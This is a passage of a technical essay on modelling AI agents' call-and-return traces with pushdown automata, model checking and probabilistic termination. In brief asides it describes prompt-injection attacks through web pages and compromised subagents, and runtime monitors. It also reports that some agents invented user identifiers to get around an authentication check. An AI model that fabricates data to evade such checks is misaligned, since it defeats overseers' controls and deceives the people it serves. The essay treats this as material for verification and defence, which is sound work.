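Since all states of the automaton accept, every prefix of a feasible trace is also feasible. This suits safety properties, which a finite prefix can violate. But it also means the trace language doesn't distinguish completed runs from unfinished ones. For example, it contains both c w r and c w. To pick out the completed runs, we need an extra condition, such as requiring the run to end in the "returning" state with an empty stack.

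So not every context-free language is the trace language of some agent. For example, the set generated by S alone is context-free, but it contains c w r without c w, the trace of the unfinished run. Koohestani and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since their pushdown theorem only goes from agents to context-free languages. For Turing-complete agents, they also state the converse, that every recursively enumerable language (one whose members some program can list) is the trace language of some agent. Taken literally, this converse has the same problem, because such a language can also leave out the traces of unfinished runs.

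*Formal Foundations for Controlled Stochastic Activity Networks* (Movaghar, 2025) considers a related model: a finite system controlled by a policy, with designated accepting states that mark successful runs. Taken together, such systems produce exactly the regular languages when policies have finite memory, and exactly the context-free languages when policies have a stack.

Movaghar obtains a given context-free language from a grammar in which every rule produces one letter followed by zero or more grammar symbols. The policy's stack holds the symbols still to be expanded. At each step, the policy outputs the top symbol and a bit indicating whether it is the only one left. The system then applies one of the rules for that symbol, and the policy reads from the system's new state what to push. A run succeeds if its final rule uses up the last symbol. The system is finite, so this model can't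 include the booking service with its unlimited queue. Movaghar mentions AI agents only as a possible application.

### Why no finite automaton accepts these logs

Every regular language is also context-free, so showing that a language is context-free doesn't show that it needs a stack. To show that the two-subtask agent does need one, we can look at the runs in which the second subtask of every split finishes without splitting again. Their logs match the pattern c\* w r (c w r r)\*, where the star means "any number of times, including none".

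The pattern is regular. If the set of completed logs were also regular, the completed logs that match the pattern would form a regular language, because one finite automaton can simulate two others at once.

A completed log contains as many c's as r's. A log with m opening calls and n repeats of c w r r has m + n c's and 1 + 2n r's, so m must be n + 1. The completed logs that match the pattern are therefore c w r (n = 0), c c w r c w r r (n = 1) and so on. The sample run is the case n = 2.

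No finite automaton accepts exactly these logs, for the same reason that none can match `open` entries with `close` entries. A finite automaton that accepted all these logs would reach the same state after two different numbers of opening calls, so it would also accept the wrong number of repeats after one of them.

The set of logs is still not regular if unfinished logs are included. After n + 1 opening calls, a log can then contain any number of repeats from 0 to n, but no more. If a finite automaton accepts all these logs and reaches the same state after two different numbers of opening calls, it will also accept too many repeats after the smaller number.

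### Bounded access and bounded height

The term "bounded stack" can mean two things. One is that the agent can reach only the top entry, while the stack can grow without limit. Such an agent is a pushdown automaton, and its traces are context-free. The term can also mean that the stack holds at most a fixed number of entries, such as ten. Only finitely many stacks are then possible, so each combination of control state and stack can be one state of a finite automaton, and the traces are regular. Koohestani and colleagues also note that finite control is enough if the design limits both the depth of the plan and the stored information.

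A depth limit makes the two-subtask agent's set of completed logs finite. If no task may split, the only completed log is c w r. If the limit goes up by one, a task can either finish directly or split into two subtasks, each of which can produce any of the N logs the old limit allowed, so the number of possible logs becomes N² + 1.

| Most callers that can wait at once | Different completed logs of the two-subtask agent | Full-height stacks with 2 kinds of waiting frame | Full-height stacks with 20 kinds |
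|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 26 | 8 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 458,330 | 32 | 3.2 million |
| 10 | about 10^181 | 1,024 | about 10^13 |

If tasks could also repeat a step any number of times, the completed logs would be infinite in number but still regular.

The last column shows how large a pushdown model becomes when it is flattened into a finite one. With 20 kinds of frame and a depth of 10, there are 20^10 full-height stacks, and storing one byte for each would take about 10 terabytes. The pushdown description uses the same 20 stack symbols and the same list of rules at any depth.

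These numbers are upper limits for real agents. If only a journey task can call a flight task, many combinations never occur. A finite automaton can also merge stacks that lead to the same behaviour from then on, but the two-subtask agent has no such stacks.

### Depth limits in practice

Products that let agents start other agents often have a low limit. OpenAI's developer documentation gives a default maximum depth of 1, counting the main session as 0. The main agent can start subagents, but these can't start any of their own. With 20 kinds of frame, that leaves 20 possible stacks, and a finite automaton is the simpler choice. EffGen's default of 3 gives 8,000, which is still manageable for a computer. (OpenAI's default settings also allow up to six agent threads to be open at once, and a single stack can't describe parallel work at any depth.)

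In OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, only agents below the maximum depth have tools for starting and inspecting further agents. Each agent can have up to five active children by default. When an operator changes the maximum depth, existing sessions gain or lose the delegation tools accordingly, so a finite model built for the old limit would be out of date.

A pushdown model without a limit avoids this problem. If the only effect of a limit is to forbid certain calls, every trace of the limited agent is also a trace of the unlimited one, so a safety rule that holds for the pushdown model holds at every limit. A limit can still change the probabilities. A two-subtask agent at its maximum depth can no longer split, so the 0.40 probability of splitting must go to the other two outcomes. If they share it in proportion to their original probabilities, the agent commits the unsafe action on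 each of the deepest tasks with a probability of 1/60, or about 1.7%, instead of 1%.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) give every agent call a limit on the depth of the calls below it. Their agents act by writing programs in a typed language (Haskell in the implementation), which run only if they pass a type checker. These programs can call further agents. In the formal model, the limit is a number, separate from the call's result type. A call with the number n + 1 asks the language model for a program whose own agent calls have numbers of at most n, and a call with the number 0 returns `Nothing`, which signals failure. In practice, the number usually comes from a configuration file.

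A depth limit can add traces as well as remove them if a blocked call returns a failure to the caller. An unlimited agent might never produce that failure, and the caller may react to it with actions that don't appear in any of the unlimited agent's traces. A pushdown model has to include the failure as a possible result of a call, or the model's safety guarantees won't apply to the limited agent.

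Zhou and colleagues need the depth limit for their main theorem, which is also about sets of traces. They define a trace as the sequence of tool calls with visible side effects. They use induction on the depth to replace every agent call with an ordinary function of the language, so any guarantee of the type system about the traces of ordinary programs also holds for programs that contain agents. For example, one of their types excludes every trace in which a program accesses a file outside its permitted directories.

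They tested this approach on the Slack tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, in a version where compromised subagents always carried out the attacker's instructions. With the policies in force, all 735 attacks failed for each of the four language models. Without them, between 425 and 621 failed, depending on the model. But the policies also blocked legitimate work, and the number of completed tasks per model fell from 494–558 to 294–351.

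The depth limit in this design doesn't make the traces regular. A generated program can loop, call its own functions recursively and store data of any size without starting a subagent. It could write n files, read n files and delete n files, for a number n that it computes, and the set of such logs isn't even context-free. Limiting the stack's height gives a finite automaton only if there are also finitely many possible frames.

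"Depth" doesn't measure quite the same thing here as in the other products either. If an agent needs to read a search result before deciding what to do, its program passes the result to a new agent call. Each round of reading and deciding can use up one level, even if the agent never delegates a subtask in the usual sense. In OpenAI's loop, ten such rounds would all stay at the same level.

### How well small finite automata fit recorded traces

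There is some evidence that small finite models are enough for real agents. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built finite automata from twelve public datasets of agent runs, including coding, web browsing and customer service. The automata have 7 to 43 states. On average, they can read at least 99.7% of the entries in a trace that wasn't used to build them (a "replay fitness" of at least 0.997).

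Cho and colleagues first turn each message into an activity, such as the name of the tool the agent called. The automaton's state is the most recent activity. A transition from one activity to another exists if the second directly followed the first somewhere in the data, except that they drop most transitions that occurred only once.

The number of states is therefore always the number of activities plus one for the start. The automata have 7 to 43 states because the datasets have 6 to 42 activity names, so the range doesn't measure how complicated the agents are. The conference abstract of *Automata from Agent Traces* calls the automata "provably minimal", but the full text proves the formula for the number of states and notes that the result isn't the minimal automaton for the observed traces.

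Fitness measured in this way can't detect nesting. For the completed logs of the two-subtask agent, the method would produce an automaton with four states, one each for the start, c, w and r. The first entry would have to be c, and the permitted pairs of consecutive entries would be c c, c w, w r, r c and r r. This automaton reads every completed log to the end, so its fitness is 1.000, although no finite automaton accepts exactly these logs. It also accepts c w r r r, in which one task returns three times.

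Cho and colleagues separately checked whether their automata reject incorrect traces. On eight datasets, the automata rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of real traces whose entries had been shuffled, so they capture much about order. They rejected fewer of the traces with a single entry missing, between 61% and 98% depending on the dataset.

Missing entries are the kind of error that matters for nesting. If the sample run's 13-entry log loses any one of seven particular entries, each a c or an r, the four-state automaton does not detect the loss, even though no completed run could produce the shortened log. Cho and colleagues acknowledge the general limitation that a false trace can pass if it preserves the statistics of neighbouring pairs.

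One of the datasets, Who\_and\_When, contains 184 failed runs of systems in which several agents delegate tasks to one another. A nine-state automaton replays them with a fitness of 1.000. It would presumably do so whether or not the tasks were nested, because the method depends only on which activities are next to each other. To test for nesting, researchers would need logs that match each return to its call, and would have to check whether the automaton rejects a log with a missing or extra return.

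The automata are more convincing as tools for prediction. Cho and colleagues measured uncertainty about the next activity across five datasets. It averaged 2.44 bits for a predictor that used only how common each activity was, and 0.93 bits for one that also used the latest activity. The best method, which also used earlier activities, reached 0.73 bits. Most of the reduction therefore came from the latest activity alone.

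Features based on the automata also helped predict which runs would fail. The best result was an AUROC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replay fitness alone scored about 0.5, because the automata could replay failed runs as well as successful ones.

The study also compared four language models on the same customer-service tasks. An automaton built from one model's traces replayed the other models' traces with an average fitness between 0.96 and 0.99, depending on the type of task. Cho and colleagues conclude that the sequence of activities depends more on the tools, tasks and prompts than on the language model. This supports basing a theory of traces on the controller, although all these tests come from one family of benchmarks.

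## Which safety rules about calls and returns can be checked without probabilities?

To check a safety rule that must hold in every run, an engineer needs to know which moves are possible, but not how likely they are. A move with probability 0.01 counts as much as one with probability 0.59. The agent has infinitely many runs, so an engineer can't check them one by one, but for a pushdown model an algorithm can decide whether any run reaches an unsafe state.

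### Finding every dangerous stack

The obvious method, working backwards from the unsafe state, never finishes for the two-subtask agent. We find the configurations from which the agent can reach the unsafe state in one move, then in two, and so on, stopping only when a step adds no new configurations. If the agent is returning with k copies of R2 on top of an R1, it needs k + 2 moves to reach the unsafe state: k to close the upper callers, one to open the R1's second subtask, and one for the unsafe action. Each further step backwards therefore adds a configuration with a longer stack.

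Bouajjani, Esparza and Maler solve this problem in *Reachability Analysis of Pushdown Automata* (1997) by describing the whole infinite set with a finite automaton. The automaton reads configurations rather than logs. It starts at a node named after the agent's control state and then reads the stack from top to bottom. Their saturation algorithm adds edges to this automaton until no more are needed.

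For the two-subtask agent, the automaton has a node for each of the agent's three control states and an accepting node called danger. At first, every stack symbol labels an edge from unsafe to danger and an edge from danger to itself, so the automaton accepts only configurations in which the unsafe action has already happened. The algorithm then adds edges by a single rule. If the agent can move from state p with X on top of the stack to state q with the string s in place of X, and the automaton can already read s on a path from q to some node n, the algorithm adds an edge from p to n with the label X. The move leaves the rest of the stack unchanged, so if the automaton accepts the later configuration, it should also accept the earlier one.

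| The agent's move | What the automaton can already read | New edge |
|---|---|---|
| A task commits the unsafe action | W, from unsafe to danger | running to danger, label W |
| A task finishes and its frame disappears | Nothing, from returning to itself | running to returning, label W |
| A caller finishes after its second subtask | Nothing, from returning to itself | returning to itself, label R2 |
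| The second subtask opens | W R2, from running to danger | returning to danger, label R1 |
| The second subtask opens | W R2, from running to returning | returning to itself, label R1 |

The move that splits a task adds nothing, because the edges it would produce already exist, so the algorithm stops after these five.

The agent's starting configuration leads to danger, as expected for an agent with an unsafe move. From the returning state, a stack with an R1 at any depth can lead to danger, whereas a stack that contains only R2s leads back to returning, which isn't an accepting node. A returning agent can therefore still do something unsafe as long as at least one caller is waiting for its first subtask. In the sample run, the agent can no longer do anything unsafe after step 8, when the journey home is settled and only one R2 remains.

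The three edges that end at returning match the three triples that generated strings in the grammar, such as ⟨running, W, returning⟩. An edge and its triple both mean that the agent can start in one state with a certain frame on top of the stack and reach another state with that frame removed.

The algorithm always stops because it never adds nodes, so the number of possible edges is fixed. With four nodes and three symbols, an automaton can have at most 48 edges. *Model Checking Procedural Programs*, by Alur, Bouajjani and Esparza, describes an efficient version that takes time at most proportional to the number of moves times the square of the number of nodes. The starting automaton must have no edges into nodes that represent control states, or the result can be wrong.

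An engineer also needs to know how the agent can reach an unsafe state. *Saturation algorithms for model-checking pushdown systems* (2014) describes Schwoon's method for extracting an actual run from the finished automaton. For example, after step 5 of the sample run, the agent is returning with R2 R1 on the stack, and the shortest path to the unsafe state adds r c u to the log. The subtask for the outward journey returns (r), the subtask for the journey home opens (c), and the agent books something without consent (u).

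### Regular rules and questions with no algorithm

Saturation also works for any rule whose violations a finite automaton can recognize, such as "never book before the user has agreed". The engineer combines the rule's automaton with the agent's model, so that each control state pairs an agent state with a rule state and the stack is unchanged. The rule holds if the combined model can't reach a violation.

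The same kind of check determines whether the agent can produce a particular log, because a finite automaton can recognize a single log. For example, the agent cannot produce c c w r r, in which a task returns after only one subtask.

Rules can also concern infinite runs, and linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such rules with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Bouajjani and colleagues show that checking an LTL formula on a pushdown system takes exponential time in the worst case, but only polynomial time in the size of the system if the formula is fixed. Since most rules are short, this is often acceptable. For the rule "the agent finishes at some point", the check finds a violation in the two-subtask agent. Starting with a W on top of the stack, the agent can split the task and again have a W on top, with the old stack untouched below, and it can repeat this forever.

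Other questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. After an update, a developer might want to know whether the new agent can produce exactly the same logs as the old one. Alur and colleagues note that this is undecidable for pushdown models in general, and so is whether one model can produce every log that another can. Checking a pushdown agent against an arbitrary context-free rule is also undecidable.

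No algorithm can answer such questions in general, because the agent and the rule may each need its own stack. Two independent stacks can hold the two halves of a Turing machine's tape, as a stack and unlimited look-ups do in the Quest Graph.

### No payment while an untrusted frame is open

Suppose the outward-journey task reads an airline's web page, which could contain hidden instructions, and then opens a subtask that pays for the flight. A cautious operator might want the rule "no payment while a frame that read untrusted text is still open". This rule is reasonable for a design such as LLM-as-Code, where the running task's prompt includes the contexts of all its callers, so the paying subtask would also read the web page.

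*Model Checking Probabilistic Operator Precedence Automata* (Pontiggia, Bartocci and Chiari, 2026) describes stack inspection as a constraint on which functions can be active at a given point in the execution. The payment rule is a constraint of this kind. A finite automaton that reads only the log can't enforce it, because it would have to detect when the task that read the web page returned, and any number of other tasks may start and return before that task does.

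Saturation can still check this rule. The modeler uses two versions of each stack symbol, with and without a mark for untrusted text, and a control state for "paying". The target is every configuration in which the agent is paying and at least one stack symbol is marked. A finite automaton can recognize these stacks by reading from the top until it finds a mark, and saturation can start from any set of configurations that a finite automaton recognizes.

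*Model-Checking LTL with Regular Valuations for Pushdown Systems* (Schwoon, Esparza and Kucera, 2001) extends LTL in the same way, so that the basic statements in a formula can depend on the whole stack. *Efficient Algorithms for Model Checking Pushdown Systems* (2000) reports that researchers had already reduced security problems for Java programs to questions about pushdown systems.

However, once the outward-journey task has returned, its frame is gone and the rule lets the agent pay again, even though the result passed to the caller may still contain a hidden instruction. A stricter model would also mark the caller when a marked frame returns, unless the result is one of a few fixed values such as "booked" or "failed". If results are free text, the mark spreads to every waiting caller as the tasks return, and the agent may never be able to pay.

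### Every task closes its own connections

A second rule is that each subtask that opens a connection must close it before it returns. The connection could be a login session with an airline, which an attacker might misuse if the agent leaves it open.

No finite automaton can check this rule at arbitrary depth, for the same reason that none can track the waiting R1s and R2s. If n tasks are nested, each may or may not have opened a connection before calling the next, which gives 2^n patterns. An automaton with fewer states reaches the same state after two different patterns, so for at least one task it can't determine whether a connection is still open when that task returns.

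Two states are enough if the automaton has a stack. Alur and colleagues give an automaton for a rule of the same form, which requires a procedure that writes to a variable to read it before returning. In our version, the state is "open" if the current task has an open connection and "none" otherwise. At a call, the automaton pushes this state and starts the new task in "none". At a return, it reports a violation if the state is "open". Otherwise, it pops the caller's state and continues from there.

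| Log entry | What happens | Connection of the current task | Stack, top first |
|---|---|---|---|
| `call` | The trip opens | none | none |
| `call` | The outward journey opens | none | none, none |
| `connect` | It logs in to the airline | open | none, none |
| `call` | The train subtask opens | none | open, none, none |
| `return` | The train is settled | open | none, none |
| `return` | The outward journey tries to return | violation | |

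(The bottom entry of the stack is for whatever called the trip. If a task may have several connections at once, the automaton needs a separate state for each combination.)

### Why marked calls and returns help

The log determines when this automaton pushes and pops its own stack. If every call and return of the pushdown agent appears in the log, the automaton's stack always has the same height as the agent's. One stack of paired symbols can then replace both, which avoids the problem of two stacks. For the two-subtask agent, the pair (R1, open) would represent a caller that is waiting for its first subtask and has an open connection.

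In 2004, Rajeev Alur and P. Madhusudan introduced the term visibly pushdown languages for the languages that such automata accept. Each letter of the alphabet either always pushes, always pops or never touches the stack. Such a log can also be described as a nested word, a sequence with an additional link from each call to its matching return. The logs of the two-subtask agent already have this form, since c always pushes and r always pops.

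These languages are closed under intersection and complement. We get the intersection by running two automata together on one stack, as above. We get the complement by making the automaton deterministic, so that it has one possible run on each log, and then swapping acceptance and rejection. The deterministic version records which pairs of states a finished task could connect, and it can be exponentially larger than the original.

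We can use these two operations to check inclusion by taking the complement of the allowed logs, intersecting it with the agent's logs and testing whether anything is left. This last test takes time cubic in the size of the combined automaton, but the complement makes the whole procedure exponential in the worst case. The developer with the updated agent can use the same check. If the update allowed callers to return after a single subtask, for example, the check would find the new log c c w r r.

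These checks require a log that records subtask calls and returns, not just tool calls. If the controller manages the stack, it can write the call and return entries itself without relying on the language model.

### Writing the connection rule in CaRet

CaRet is a temporal logic for nested words. It has the operators of LTL, including □ for "at every point from now on" and ◇ for "at some point from now on", as well as versions that stay within one task. In CaRet, the connection rule is:

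□ (connect → ◇ᵃ disconnect)

The formula means that whenever a task opens a connection, that same task later closes it before returning. The small "a" stands for "abstract". An abstract path jumps from each call directly to the matching return, skipping everything that subtasks do, and ends before the current task's own return.

Without the "a", this would be an ordinary LTL formula, which would also accept a run in which a subtask returns with its connection still open and the caller closes it later. Such mistakes are a practical concern if a language model writes the formulas. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, leading models produce LTL with correct syntax more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often fail to express the intended rule. Even a verifier that works correctly would then check a different rule from the intended one.

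The CaRet formula is slightly stronger than our original rule. A task that opens a connection and then runs forever, without closing it or returning, violates the formula. The two-state automaton would miss this because it detects violations only at returns.

CaRet also has a "next" operator that goes from a call to its matching return, so it can express conditions on a whole subtask, such as "if the trip is within budget when the booking subtask opens, it is still within budget when that subtask returns". A checker for such logics turns the formula into a nested-word automaton, whose size can be exponential in the length of the formula, and combines it with the agent. Alur and colleagues classify the problem as EXPTIME-complete, so long formulas can take a long time to check.

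### When one event closes several tasks

If the user cancels the trip while the agent is booking the train, the controller may discard all open frames at once. A visibly pushdown automaton can't model this with a single `cancel` entry in the log, because it pops at most one stack symbol per entry. Checking the connection rule wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the discarded tasks never return.

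Operator precedence languages cover such cases by assigning one of three relations to each pair of letters. The automaton compares the letter on top of the stack with the next letter in the log, and their relation determines whether it pushes a symbol, updates the top one or pops it. A pop doesn't use up the next letter, so a single `cancel` can cause repeated pops until the letter on top of the stack has a different relation to it. These languages are strictly more expressive than visibly pushdown languages but are still closed under intersection and complement.

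The corresponding logic is POTL (Precedence Oriented Temporal Logic), which can express rules about exceptions. Pontiggia and colleagues apply it to a program in which Alice and Bob each choose a café by simulating the other's reasoning, and the simulations call each other. If the two choices differ, the program discards every frame up to the most recent query and tries again. One of their formulas requires that no such mismatch ends a call to Alice's procedure if the call starts with a certain parameter above a threshold. Checking this requires the logic to exclude mismatches in the simulations inside the call. The rule "no cancellation ends a task that has an open connection" has a similar structure.

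Without probabilities, checking POTL is also complete for exponential time. *POPACheck* (Pontiggia, Bartocci and Chiari, 2025) presents a tool that checks a part of POTL on probabilistic models. Agent developers may be able to handle cancellations more simply by having the controller write a separate `aborted` entry for every frame it discards. Each entry then pops one symbol, so a visibly pushdown automaton is enough.

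### A monitor with its own stack

The two-state automaton can also check a live agent. The controller sends it every call, return, `connect` and `disconnect`, and the automaton needs only one bit of memory for each open task. If a task tries to return with an open connection, the controller can refuse the return or close the connection. For the payment rule, the monitor's stack records, for each open task, whether it or any of its callers has read untrusted text. A new task inherits this record from its caller, so the monitor only has to check the current task before a payment.

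Such a monitor doesn't need a model of the language model or a list of possible tasks, but it checks only the current run. It can't show that the agent will never attempt a violation, and blocking one doesn't complete the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of customer-service agents in which enforcement blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get around an authentication check.

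Grammar-constrained decoding also uses automata, and sometimes a stack, but it restricts a single output of the language model. As Asadulaev (2026) explains in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, an automaton tracks the text written so far and, at each step, excludes every token that would break the required format, such as that of a tool call. A finite automaton can't describe a format that can contain itself, such as a tree whose nodes contain further nodes, so Asadulaev's program adds a stack with at most 64 entries.

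*Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) shows why a real stack is worth using even when its height is limited. Flattening the stack into a finite automaton multiplies the number of states, as it does for an agent with a depth limit, and an earlier method stores a table that grows with the square of that number. With two symbols and a height of 10, the stack alone makes the table about a million times larger. The new method takes polynomial time. The paper also reports that four open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, consistently failed when asked for a short, correctly nested sequence of two kinds of brackets, which is a good reason to let a program keep track of nesting.

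Constrained decoding uses a stack that starts empty with each output and tracks brackets, whereas the monitor's stack tracks tasks over the whole run. A correctly formatted payment request can still violate the payment rule, because the request doesn't show which frames are open. The two methods can work together if the decoder also has access to the run's history. Agent-C, a system covered in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, enforces rules about the order of actions while the model is writing its next tool call. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion rate from 66.1% to 70.6%, because the model wrote a permitted call instead of having a forbidden one blocked.

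### What current agent verifiers use

Of the 38 studies surveyed in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 13 rely on temporal logic and four on graphs or automata. The graphs and automata category covers finite automata, finite-state machines and directed graphs, and no study is listed as using a pushdown model.

AgentProof, a typical graph-based tool, extracts a graph of the possible steps from an agent built with LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's ADK, and compiles each rule into a finite automaton. It checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of 18 workflows, 55% failed a rule about human approval. AgentVerify also places the language model inside a finite-state machine and lets it choose freely among the permitted moves. This is much like the controller in this theory, but without a stack.

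The survey criticizes static tools because they handle only finite workflows specified in advance, while many agents plan as they go. A pushdown model would remove part of this restriction, since it allows any depth and order of subtasks. It would still need a fixed list of task types and what each type can do.

The runtime monitor AgentSpec checks each rule in milliseconds and prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by code agents. The survey finds that such monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short stretches of a run. The connection rule needs a guarantee over a longer stretch, because hundreds of steps in subtasks can come between the `connect` and the task's own return.

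The survey may have missed relevant work. Its repeat search in September 2026 found eleven suitable studies that were not among the 38, ten of which already existed at the time of the first search. Algorithms and software for checking pushdown models are available, so their absence doesn't explain why agent verification lacks such models. Engineers have used the pushdown checker Moped on Linux drivers, and its extension jMoped automatically translates Java programs into pushdown systems.

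## How likely is a run to finish, or to do something unsafe?

Saturation shows that the two-subtask agent can reach its unsafe state, but an operator would also want to know how often this happens. In *Model Checking Probabilistic Pushdown Automata*, Esparza, Kučera and Mayr (2006) derive equations for computing such probabilities for every pPDA. Etessami and Yannakakis independently derived essentially the same equations for recursive Markov chains in *Recursive Markov Chains, Stochastic Grammars, and Monotone Systems of Nonlinear Equations*. (The first versions of the two papers date from 2004 and 2005.) For the two-subtask agent, the equations give an unsafe action in about 4.58% of runs.

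### Two notations for the same process

A recursive Markov chain describes the same kind of process as a pPDA, but as a set of flow charts that can call one another. Each flow chart, or component, has entry nodes, exit nodes and ordinary nodes, and the arrows between them have probabilities. A component can also contain boxes, each of which stands for a call to a component, possibly the same one. An arrow into a box starts the called component at one of its entries. When that component reaches an exit, the caller continues from the matching return port of the box.

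The two-subtask agent needs only one component, which has one entry, one exit and a node for the unsafe state. The component also contains two boxes, B1 and B2, which both call the component itself.

| Arrow in the component | Probability | Same move in the pushdown automaton |
|---|---|---|
| From the entry to the exit | 0.59 | W leaves the stack |
| From the entry into B1 | 0.40 | W R1 replaces W |
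| From the entry to the unsafe node | 0.01 | The state becomes unsafe |
| From the return port of B1 into B2 | 1 | W R2 replaces R1 |
| From the return port of B2 to the exit | 1 | R2 leaves the stack |

At any moment, the stack is the sequence of boxes that the run is inside. B1 corresponds to R1, and B2 to R2.

We can translate any other pPDA by making a component for each stack symbol, with one entry and one exit per control state. If a run enters the component for X at p and leaves it at q, the agent started in state p with X on top of the stack and was in state q once X was gone. Etessami and Yannakakis show how to translate in both directions in time proportional to the size of the model, so results about one kind of model also apply to the other.

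A component's exits are the different results a subtask can return. The two-subtask agent has one exit, so a return signals to the caller only that the subtask has ended. An agent whose subtasks report success or failure needs two exits, which makes some questions much harder to answer.

### An equation from the first move

Let x be the probability that a task, once opened, eventually returns. Its first move settles most of the matter. With probability 0.59, the task finishes immediately. With probability 0.01, it commits the unsafe action and never returns. With probability 0.40, it splits, and then both subtasks have to return. Each does so with probability x, because subtasks follow the same rules as the original task. The second subtask's moves don't depend on what happened in the first, so both return with probability x². This gives

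x = 0.59 + 0.40x²

The general equations follow the same pattern. Let [pXq] be the probability that an agent in state p with X on top of the stack eventually removes X and is then in state q. Esparza and colleagues add up the contributions of all the possible first moves:

| First move, with probability a | Contribution to [pXq] |
|---|---|
| Remove X and go to state q | a |
| Replace X with Y and go to state r | a · [rYq] |
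| Replace X with Y Z and go to state r | a · [rYt] · [tZq], added up over all states t |

These are the triples of the earlier grammar, with probabilities in place of letters. The rule A → w r | c A c A r becomes the equation for x because its first alternative has probability 0.59, and its second, which contains A twice, has probability 0.40.

### Why the smallest solution is the right one

The equation for x has two solutions, (25 − √35)/20, or about 0.9542, and (25 + √35)/20, or about 1.5458. Only the smaller one can be a probability, so the agent completes its work safely in about 95.4% of runs.

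The choice is less obvious when both solutions could be probabilities. Suppose the agent has no unsafe move, splits with probability 0.60 and finishes immediately with probability 0.40. The equation x = 0.40 + 0.60x² then has the solutions 2/3 and 1. The solution 1 corresponds to the circular argument that every task returns if every subtask returns. This argument is consistent but gives no reason to believe that the subtasks do return.

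We can find the right solution by adding up the probabilities of finished runs, starting with the least nested. In the original example, we put x = 0 into the right-hand side, then put in each new result. The first result, 0.59, is the probability that a task finishes without splitting. The next, 0.59 + 0.40 × 0.59², or about 0.729, also includes runs in which one caller waits. The next two are 0.803 and 0.848. Every finished run has a finite depth, so it is eventually included, and the results approach the probability of finishing.

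They also can't exceed any non-negative solution s. We start at 0, which is at most s, and substituting a larger number into the right-hand side never gives a smaller result, so every result stays at or below s. Their limit is a solution, so it must be the smallest one. Both papers prove this for whole systems of equations, where the argument works because all the coefficients are non-negative.

### The probability of an unsafe action

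Let y be the probability that a task, or any subtask below it, commits the unsafe action. The task can do so in its first move. If it splits instead, either the first subtask leads to the unsafe action, or the first returns and the second leads to it:

y = 0.01 + 0.40(y + xy)

With x known, this equation is linear in y, and its solution is about 0.0458. Since x and y add up to exactly 1, endless runs have probability 0. Such a run would have to open infinitely many frames without ever taking the unsafe action.

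The probability of an unsafe run, y, equals the average number of unsafe actions per run, because a run ends at its first unsafe action. The agent has a 1% chance of taking that action each time it opens a frame, so y is 0.01 times N, the average number of frames it opens in a run. It opens one frame for the original task, plus those for the subtasks if it splits, so N = 1 + 0.40(N + xN). This is the equation for y divided by 0.01. N is about 4.58, which makes y about 0.046.

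An operator who knows the hazard per frame and the average number of frames from logs can multiply them without a pushdown model. The model is useful for predicting how the number of frames will change, for example after an update that makes the agent delegate more often.

The same numbers give the risk at any point during a run. Esparza and colleagues calculate the probability for a stack one symbol at a time. In the two-subtask agent, an active W and a waiting R1 each have one more task to complete, so each contributes a factor of x to the probability of finishing safely. An R2 contributes a factor of 1. In the sample run, the risk starts at 4.6%, then rises to 9.0% when the trip splits and to 13.1% when the outward journey splits too. It falls back to 4.6% once the outward journey is settled and to zero after the journey home.

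Etessami and Yannakakis also turn questions about reaching a state into questions about returning. They add a special exit to every component and send the agent there when it reaches the state. When a component returns through this exit, its caller also returns through its own special exit. If the state represents an unsafe action, reaching it works like an error that closes all open tasks.

*On Certificates, Expected Runtimes, and Termination in Probabilistic Pushdown Automata* (Winkler and Katoen, 2023) includes an example whose equations can describe an agent with ordinary failures of this kind. A task succeeds immediately with probability 1/2 and fails immediately with probability 1/4. Otherwise it opens two subtasks in turn and fails as soon as one of them does. Overall, the task succeeds with probability 2 − √2 (about 59%) and fails with probability √2 − 1 (about 41%).

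### The delegation threshold

Suppose an update makes the agent split tasks more often and finish them immediately less often, while the hazard stays at 0.01 per frame. The table shows the results, along with those for an agent with no hazard.

| Probability of splitting | Unsafe runs, hazard 0.01 | Average frames, hazard 0.01 | Runs that finish, no hazard | Average frames, no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
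| 0.40 | 4.6% | 4.58 | 100% | 5 |
| 0.45 | 7.5% | 7.48 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.50 | 14.1% | 14.1 | 100% | infinite |
| 0.60 | 37.7% | 37.7 | 66.7% | infinite |

The threshold is easiest to see without the hazard. The number of tasks the agent still has to deal with, including the active one and the second subtask of every R1, starts at 1. It falls by one when a task finishes immediately and rises by one when a task splits, so it is a random walk, and the run ends when it reaches zero. The walk drifts towards zero if finishing is more likely than splitting, but if splitting is more likely, it drifts upwards and may never reach zero. When the probability of splitting is 0.60, one run in three never finishes.

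At exactly 0.50, the walk has no drift. It reaches zero with probability 1, but some runs take so long that the average number of frames is infinite. Winkler and Katoen therefore distinguish termination with probability 1 from positive almost-sure termination, which also requires a finite average running time.

Mathematicians have studied this threshold since the 19th century in branching processes, which model populations whose members independently have random numbers of offspring. A task that splits corresponds to a member with two offspring, and a run that finishes corresponds to a population that dies out. With no hazard, the threshold is an average of one subtask opened per task. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that termination in one-exit recursive Markov chains is equivalent to extinction in branching processes with several types of member.

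None of the checks in the previous section could detect the threshold, because the agents on either side of it can make exactly the same moves. Whether an event has probability 1 in a pPDA can therefore depend on the exact probabilities, whereas in a finite Markov chain it depends only on which moves are possible.

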